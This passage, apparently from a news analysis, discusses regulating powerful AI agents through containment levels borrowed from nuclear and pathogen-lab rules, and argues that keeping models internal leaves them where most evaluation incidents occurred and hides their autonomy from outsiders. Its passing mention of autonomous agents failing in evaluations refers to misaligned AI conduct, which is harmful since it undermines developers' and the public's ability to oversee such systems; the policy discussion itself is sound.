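The proposal takes its levels from the rules for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The laboratory rules let scientists work with the worst pathogens, but only in a few buildings with very good containment. If AI were regulated the same way, the strongest agents would still work with little human direction, but in fewer places and with less access to the outside world.

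Withholding a model from customers does less than that. ITPro notes that the incidents have come largely from the companies' own evaluations, not from customers. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. A company that keeps its strongest agents for its own staff protects the public from misuse but leaves those agents in the setting where most of the known failures occurred. Outsiders would also find it harder to judge how autonomous AI had become, because the most autonomous agents would appear only in records their developers control.
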